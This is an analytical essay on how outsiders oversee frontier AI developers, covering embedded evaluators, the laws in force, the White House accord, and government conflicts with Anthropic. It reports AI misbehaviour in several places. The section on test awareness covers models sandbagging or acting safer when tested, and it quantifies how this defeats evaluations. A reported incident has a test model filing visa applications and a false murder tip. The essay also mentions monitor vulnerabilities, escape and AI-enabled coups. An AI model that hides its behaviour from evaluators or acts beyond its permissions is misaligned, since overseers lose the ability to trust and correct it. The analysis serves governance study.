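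A week after the announcement, Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. One standard for judging it is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter from AI Evaluator Forum. Its more than one hundred signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Charles Foster, who works on policy at METR and signed in a personal capacity.

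The signatories want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to have candid private conversations with staff. Anthropic comes close to providing this access. It is also working with more than one evaluator, as the signatories recommend. The signatories hope that evaluators will say publicly where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees.

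Redaction is the weaker part. The signatories would allow it only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. In the research-speed assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and its stated reason might well count as protecting intellectual property. A time limit would therefore probably make more difference than a limit on the reasons for redaction. Training secrets lose their value as the technology advances, so figures too sensitive to publish in 2026 might be harmless two years later. Publishing them then would let outsiders check whether METR had been right and decide how far to trust it next time, though it would be too late to help anyone stop the model in question.

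Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Others can repeat an analysis only if they are allowed to see the figures it used.

Embedded evaluators could tell outsiders when there is something to investigate, a job that earlier seemed to belong only to insiders. They see much of what employees see, but they have a different employer and expect to write about it. This is the strongest reply so far to the claim that outside oversight cannot work without independent people on the inside, because some of those people can be outsiders.

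The chief executive cannot dismiss METR's staff, but the arrangement is voluntary and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Six people also cannot follow everything that happens at a large developer, so they still depend on employees to tell them where to look. The letter's signatories call embedding a complement to broader outside oversight, not a replacement for it.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

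Anthropic chose its own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did before the reform there. Besides METR, they include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and the company is in early discussions with others. (The signatories of the White House accord also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The next section covers the deadline.)

Financial arrangements differ a lot between these evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access and free tokens, the units they use to bill for model use. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and in the Anthropic assessment it used them mostly to analyse data. Free tokens give METR less incentive to please a company than a fee would, and if it offended one, it would mainly risk losing access.

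Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic will pay Accenture, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

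Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough that it is unlikely to depend on any one client, but the partnership may matter much more to the people at Faculty who run the evaluations. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has some interest in the public thinking well of the technology. The open letter does not forbid a company to pay its evaluator, but it does rule out other significant business between the two and payment that depends on the findings.

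AI companies can also reward evaluators with jobs. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR handled the matter properly, but few people can assess a leading AI developer, and the developers want to hire those same people. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between the industry and auditing, in either direction. They also recommend standardising the terms of audits so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and they consider new ways of paying for audits urgent.

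The easiest improvement may be to copy the Gujarat reform. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the evaluators. This would matter more with a single dominant developer, because an evaluator that displeased it would have no other leading company to assess.

An embedded evaluator could also check directly whether the company has fixed a problem, whereas a visiting one may need a new invitation. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in live use, but that METR has not verified this.

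### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can often tell the two apart, and that some reason about how to respond. Models may deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer and more cooperative than they are. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that this increasingly affects "black-box" tests, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Tests for deception are the most vulnerable because they look for the behaviour that a deceptive model would hide.

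Evaluators can be much more likely to miss dangerous behaviour if a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. For example, if a model does something dangerous in 1% of its ordinary tasks, an evaluator who gives it 200 realistic tasks has an 87% chance of seeing this at least once. If the model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, the chance falls to 18%, and the evaluator would need about 2,000 tasks to get back to 87%. If it recognises every test, the evaluator won't see the behaviour however many tasks they use.

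More access helps in two ways. First, white-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internals as well as its answers. Second, evaluators can read a model's raw reasoning, as the companies in the February pilot let METR do, and this may show that the model suspects it is being tested. Reading the reasoning works only while it stays readable and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. O'Brien wants policymakers to ensure that it stays readable.

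Evaluators can also study a model's real work. METR proposes to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse problems. Because these incidents occur during ordinary research, there is less reason to suspect that the model was behaving better than usual because it was being tested. This analysis requires access to the company's internal records, which may be the best technical argument for embedding evaluators.

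Embedding lets an evaluator learn what the company knows, but the company may be fooled too. If a model behaves well in every test that anyone runs, METR can know everything Anthropic knows and still be wrong. The surveillance court had a similar problem, since nobody at the NSA fully understood the system the court was asking about. Internal safety teams would do no better if they relied on the same tests, so the problem does not favour internal checks over external ones. But it is a reason not to treat a clean evaluation as permission to use a model for research.

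### What reaches the evaluator and what reaches the public

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | The model's answers, some of them from a weaker model | Results that other testers can try to repeat |
| Pilot, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and confidential information at four companies | Conclusions about the industry, with some details missing without notice |
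| Assessment, August to October 2026 | Extensive records and interviews at one company, but no use of unreleased models | An estimate, its range and a list of the kinds of evidence removed |
| Embedded access, from October 2026 | Nearly everything the company's own risk assessors can see | Conclusions the company cannot veto, without whatever it redacts |

The evaluators who saw the most could show the public the smallest share of what they relied on, because the figures most useful for judging how fast a company is moving are also the ones a rival would most like to have. With deeper access, the public therefore has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is usually an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a comforting answer than Anthropic does. But the public cannot tell from a redacted report whether the evaluator has been careless or too friendly to the company, and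 would have to wait for events to show whether it was right.

A second evaluator with its own access to the raw evidence would help. Readers have more reason to believe a conclusion when two independent organisations reach it from the same figures, which readers cannot see themselves. If the two disagree, readers at least learn that the evidence is ambiguous.

Embedded evaluators would remove most of the delay in finding out about the research model. They could learn of it when employees did, ask what permissions it had, and hear staff objections. This access would not let them stop it, so someone with authority over the leadership would have to act on what they found. The open letter asks for evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered contact with company boards for this sort of reason. OpenAI's directors might have fared better in 2023 with a detailed report from people who did not work for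 Sam Altman.

Governments, the other obvious audience, have not had the full evidence so far either. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee published her letter, which illustrates why a company might hesitate to send it secrets. Because of the refusal, a handful of METR's staff know more about the pace of Anthropic's research than the legislators trying to examine it.

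## What the law lets regulators know, and how fast they can act

METR got its information because Anthropic chose to give it access. A few laws require AI developers to tell governments certain things, but most of these duties begin when a company releases a model or when somebody gets hurt. The model in the running example could do its research for months without either happening.

### What California's SB 53 requires

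California's law on the most advanced AI models, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

Each of them must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal deployment, including how the company reviews a model before using it extensively in-house and how it handles the risk that a model gets around its controls. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Leaders can still rewrite their promises, as Anthropic's did in February, but the old promises bind them until they do.

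The public learns about individual models through transparency reports, which a company must publish when it deploys a new model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a report on it.

The state gets a little more information. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Of the duties in force in December 2026, this one comes closest to requiring a developer to tell a government about the research model.

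SB 53 gives the agency only a summary of the company's risk assessment, and the company can set a different "reasonable schedule" for sending it by writing to the agency. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The definition doesn't cover speeding up AI research, so a company could truthfully report a low risk of escape without mentioning that the model writes most of the code that trains its successor. The summaries are confidential, and legislators dropped an earlier plan to make the underlying assessments public.

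A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the agency within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That could apply to the research model before it hurts anyone, but the deadline starts when the company notices the deception.

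SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban probably would not have applied to the difference METR found between Anthropic's public and private risk reports, because the public wording matched the company's best estimate.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of the maximum in an earlier draft. A dominant developer would stand to gain far more than that from a breach, so the inspection game implies that the fine alone could not deter it. It may still deter a company that cares about its reputation, since a lawsuit by the attorney general would be embarrassing whatever the size of the fine.

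### What employees may report

An employee could tell the state about the research model before the next quarterly summary. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts or policies to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. This is close to the standard Hastings-Woodhouse wanted for a government project. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and employees who win a lawsuit can recover their lawyers' fees.

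The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer who comes across a risk by chance may have to rely on more general employment law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Some evaluators now work inside the company, but an employee who confides in one does so without this particular protection.

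Knowing that a secret model exists may not be enough either, because the employee needs some reason to think it dangerous.

### Checking what companies disclose

California has to rely heavily on what companies choose to write down. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check it. They think this suits a period when legislating too early may lock in bad rules and legislating too late leaves people exposed.

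The first half of that bargain is stronger than the second. Ziosi and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They count the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices that will shape the law for years. Detail matters because a company that promises "appropriate safeguards" can hardly ever break its promise. If the framework names the tests a model must pass before the company uses it in its research, an official can ask for the results.

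SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but the company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could compare the versions two years after publication, which would help to judge the company's honesty but would come too late to affect the model.

The agency recruits from the same small pool of experts as the companies. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

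Several states are trying to create a supply of qualified auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes measures enacted in 2026, some of which the coalition campaigned for. Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access, how long companies keep the results, and what they publish. The law also requires developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports before deploying a new model, and provide summaries of risk assessments, much as California does.

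California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from selling audits. A companion law, SB 813, calls for a state agency to convene groups to write standards for the auditors. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to study licensing, and could lead to a bill in early 2027.

A register keeps out obviously unqualified auditors, but a company can still choose the most lenient auditor on it, as Gujarat's factories could before the reform there.

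### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach with a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, so a company that is slow to make that determination also pushes back its deadline. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of examining banks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

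The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger enforcement powers than California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that developers make some disclosures directly to European regulators, while California requires them to publish transparency reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This notice can come before training has finished. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

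For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. If the Commission had a 30% chance of catching and punishing a breach, the expected loss would be $450 million, enough to deter many breaches.

But these rules concern models that companies put on the European market. The act exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes also falls outside. If the leaders in the example never intend to sell the research model, they probably do not have to tell the Commission about it. If they plan to sell it later, an official in Brussels might hear of it before anyone in California. Which case applies therefore depends largely on what the company says it plans to do.

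### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

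- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

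This design is sensible, and because it covers training, it could apply to a model the company never releases. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI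 task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

As Stan notes, the pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. An audit of that length starting on 31 December would end around 18 March, so the board committees will probably hold their first reviews without any audit results.

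Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord also does not say what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord's wording does leave these questions open.

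The government took a harder tone on incident reporting in October. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a murder from another Anthropic model, or possibly the same one. Anthropic discovered the government-related incidents in late September and reported them on 8 and 9 October. The task force responded that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for companies, but it did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose one.

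In this case, the government learned of the first application about five months after it happened, and the company itself did not know for most of that time. A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by at most about two weeks. California's deadline would not have helped either, because a fake visa application that harms nobody is probably not a critical safety incident.

The task force must also report within 120 days on AI risks and the government's role in overseeing them, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* (2026). Its report is therefore due around February 2027.

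### Proposals for stronger powers

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were asking for more outside scrutiny. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development work. The main weakness of Anthropic's current arrangement is that its chief executive can dismiss the evaluators, and the bill would remove that power.

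Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that licenses and disciplines stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Such an organisation could hire specialists at industry salaries and revise its tests faster than a legislature can revise a statute. No single firm controls a body with many members, but a dominant developer would supply most of the money and nearly all of the expertise.

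The same problem applies even more clearly to Elon Musk's suggestion that rival companies test each other's models, since a dominant developer has no rival capable of testing its models.

Anthropic's plan of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse any AI deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft and wants regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would first test every model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

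The FAA comparison can be used both for and against giving a regulator this power, because the agency had exactly this power over the 737 MAX but lacked the facts it needed to use it. Boeing's authorised representatives worked for Boeing, so Amodei's authorised testers would differ from them in an important way if they did not work for the developer. The reach of the mandatory tests would also depend on how the final text defines "deployment". If Congress copied California's definition, the tests would miss a model that only does research, even though automated research is one of the four dangers.

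In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, one of which deals directly with the research model. He proposed "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and measures to pace the whole field. A speed limit applies even if the company never releases anything. Enforcing one would be hard because the speed is difficult to measure. For example, some of METR's estimates for Anthropic were above two and others were below it, so a company and its regulator could disagree in good faith for months about whether the company had exceeded a limit of two.

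Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing alone cannot change how companies behave. She also wants agreed ways of measuring risk, a channel for telling the right outsiders about a failed test, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. The FRONTIER Act's evaluators would supply information, but someone would need something like Amodei's blocking power to act on it.

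### Whether such rules protect the leaders

Critics suspect that companies ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to shape regulation in its own interest, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that the company had supported exempting smaller firms. SB 53 does put most of its duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and its preamble includes the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

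That answers the charge for start-ups, but less convincingly for companies just behind the leader, which are the ones that might stop it from becoming dominant. Suppose a thorough annual audit costs $20 million. A developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 4% of it on the audit, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The leaders also have the most say in writing the tests, and would naturally write ones that suit their own models.

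But the rules in force cost little, and a company with half a billion dollars in sales can afford to write a quarterly summary. The worry applies more to the proposed rules, especially mandatory testing before release. A common fund like Gujarat's, financed by a levy proportional to revenue, would remove most of the unfairness.

### A timeline for the research model

Suppose the dominant developer starts using its model on 1 January 2027, and sent California its latest quarterly summary the day before. It complies with every law and has signed the accord, but volunteers no other information unless the table says otherwise.

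| Source of information | When an outsider would first learn of the model | When that outsider could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, if the company has invited them | About 1 January | No power to stop it |
| Accord, board committee | By 31 January, if it meets on time and staff tell it | 31 January, if the board can overrule the chief executive |
| Accord, external auditor | No deadline; about 18 March for an eleven-week audit | No power to stop it |
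| California, quarterly summary | 31 March, if the summary mentions the model | No power to stop it |
| California, incident report | 15 days after the company discovers an incident | No power to stop it |
| New York, incident report | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident happened | No power to stop it |
| Illinois, annual audit | As late as the end of 2027, if the audit covers internal use | No power to stop it |
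| European Union | Probably never, if the company does not plan to sell the model | Could restrict sales in Europe, but not the research |

The June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). This model has no release, so the order does not add a date. Outsiders could not examine the details because the framework behind the order was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups used their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it.

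An employee who is protected by SB 53 and has grounds to think the model dangerous could go to the attorney general in the first week, before most of these dates. But SB 53 would give the attorney general no power to halt the model. A court might grant an emergency order under a more general law, though the state would have to persuade a judge of the danger based on one person's account of a secret system. The federal government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026 (the next section explains how), but a model that only does research is not on the market.

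The California date shows most clearly how little time a regulator might have. In the earlier example, the overseer had about three months before the model's successor took over the research. A summary that arrived on 31 March would reach the state a day or so before that deadline, and an official would still have to read it, understand it and find someone able to act. If the company instead began at a random point in the quarter, the state would have six weeks on average.

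The board committee is the only body in the table with a date for stopping the model, and it is part of the company. If the founders control the votes that elect the directors, as they partly do at Anthropic, the committee's power depends on the same founders it would have to overrule.

SB 53 already requires a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. If a small change to the law also made the company send that review to the state before such use began, the Office of Emergency Services would get its first official notice by 1 January instead of 31 March, without any extra testing. But California would then hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets in an agency built to respond to wildfires, and it would still need a separate law before it could tell the company to wait.

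## Whether oversight moves power to the overseer

A legislature that lets an overseer halt a dominant developer gives that overseer a lot of power, which it might use for something other than safety. One argument is that this only moves power from the developer to the overseer. A dominant developer will obey an outsider only if the outsider controls something it needs, such as electricity, chips, permission to sell, or its leaders' freedom from arrest. An overseer that can stop the developer by withholding one of these can use the same threat to make it do other things. If the overseer has a single boss, one person still controls the most powerful AI in the world. That may be worse than before if the boss is a head of government, who already commands an army.

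The argument's weakest step is the claim that an overseer able to ruin a company can demand whatever it wants from it. A tax inspector could ruin most small businesses, but inspectors in well-run countries rarely tell a business whom to hire, because the law limits what they may ask for and courts enforce the limits. The conclusion also fails if no single person controls the overseer. In 2026, two conflicts between the American government and Anthropic tested both points.

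### How a veto turns into a command

An overseer that can only learn about a developer takes little power from it, because the developer's leaders still decide what it does. METR, for example, could not tell Anthropic what to build. Inspectors do gain some influence, since they can threaten to publish what they find. A government inspector could also copy training methods and pass them to a favoured rival.

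The power to block is harder to contain. Suppose permission to release a model is worth $1 billion to a company. The company would accept any demand that costs it less than that to avoid losing the permission, even a demand unrelated to safety. Every new model needs a new permission, so the overseer can make new demands every few months. Permission can be worth even more to a dominant company, whose leaders might agree to almost anything if using a model for research would secure its lead for years. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, predicts that any such choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

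A veto still gives an overseer less power than a right to command, because a company that dislikes the overseer's conditions for approval can drop its plan and keep what it has. An overseer that can direct the company can take away that choice.

How much power an overseer needs also depends on when it steps in. A veto is enough before the research model starts work. Three months later, the overseer may have to order the company to discard code and retrain the successor, which means directing the company's research. A long oversight lag therefore makes power more likely to move to the overseer, even when the overseer means well.

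### The models that disappeared in June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme. Agencies would write classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

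Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Everyone lost access, presumably because a company cannot easily check every user's nationality. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

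The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and Fable 5 was its public version. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. If the jailbreak worked, criminals might have been able to use those abilities. The Commerce Department also acted much faster than the FAA or the NRC did in the older cases.

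Transformer objected to the method because the department had no formal testing process, had no agreed threshold for what was too dangerous, and used export laws for a purpose they were not designed for. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials feared the model or disliked the company. Transformer noted that Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

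Once an overseer has used its veto, it may only need to ask the next time. OpenAI had received no order, but on 26 June it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman introduced this as "bad news", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. As early as May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading companies saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

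The administration finished the scheme's detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to people at the briefings cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. Semafor reported that some companies worried that firms outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

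By October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal website Lawfare. He also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank very critical of Trump, but some conservatives agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the approval system as involuntary, although the order claimed it was voluntary.

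Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, made the seemingly opposite complaint that the order was too weak because companies did not have to take part. The two criticisms are compatible. A mandatory law would give officials more authority on paper, but it would also define what they may ask for and how companies can appeal. Officials who rely on requests and implied threats have no such limits.

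In these events, officials clearly decided when two companies could release their models and to whom, but the events don't show that officials demanded anything unrelated to security in return. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries that secrecy would let officials, for instance, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, and that the public might never find out.

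### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The other conflict was about who decides how the military uses AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. In trying to limit the government's use of Claude, Anthropic lacked information, as outside overseers usually do.

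In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 the head of the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat was to exclude Anthropic as a danger. With the second, Hegseth was trying to direct the company by conscripting it as essential.

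Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

The government argued that a supplier must not control lawful military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. One of his deputies, Emil Michael, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which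 he called illegal. After the government lost in California, Thayer (2026) made its case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the court had underestimated the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for the armed forces.

This is the relocation argument in reverse, with a company gaining control over the state. It deserves more weight when the developer is dominant. If only one company can supply the best model, its terms of service may restrict the army more tightly than the law does, and voters cannot remove its chief executive.

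The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded what the law on supply-chain risks allows. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic, which the court found hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour. On 4 March, for example, a day after the date on the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

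The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a separate challenge to an exclusion under a different law, passed in 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

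The California court saw Claude's similarity to every other black-box model as a reason not to single out Anthropic. But at the Washington hearing, the judges who later formed the majority suggested that the technology's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could together justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Since all advanced models are somewhat unpredictable, that reasoning would let officials exclude almost any AI company they distrusted.

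On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

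The government did not gain command of Anthropic, which kept its two restrictions and lost the business. The company could refuse partly because Hegseth had alternatives, as he told Amodei. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work soon afterwards. If Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, Hegseth would have had to accept its terms or force it to change them. His threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests he would have considered forcing it.

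### Leaders who want to seize power

So far the overseer has been the one asking for too much. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how either company executives or government officials could use AI to seize control of a country. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's jobs and obey one person.

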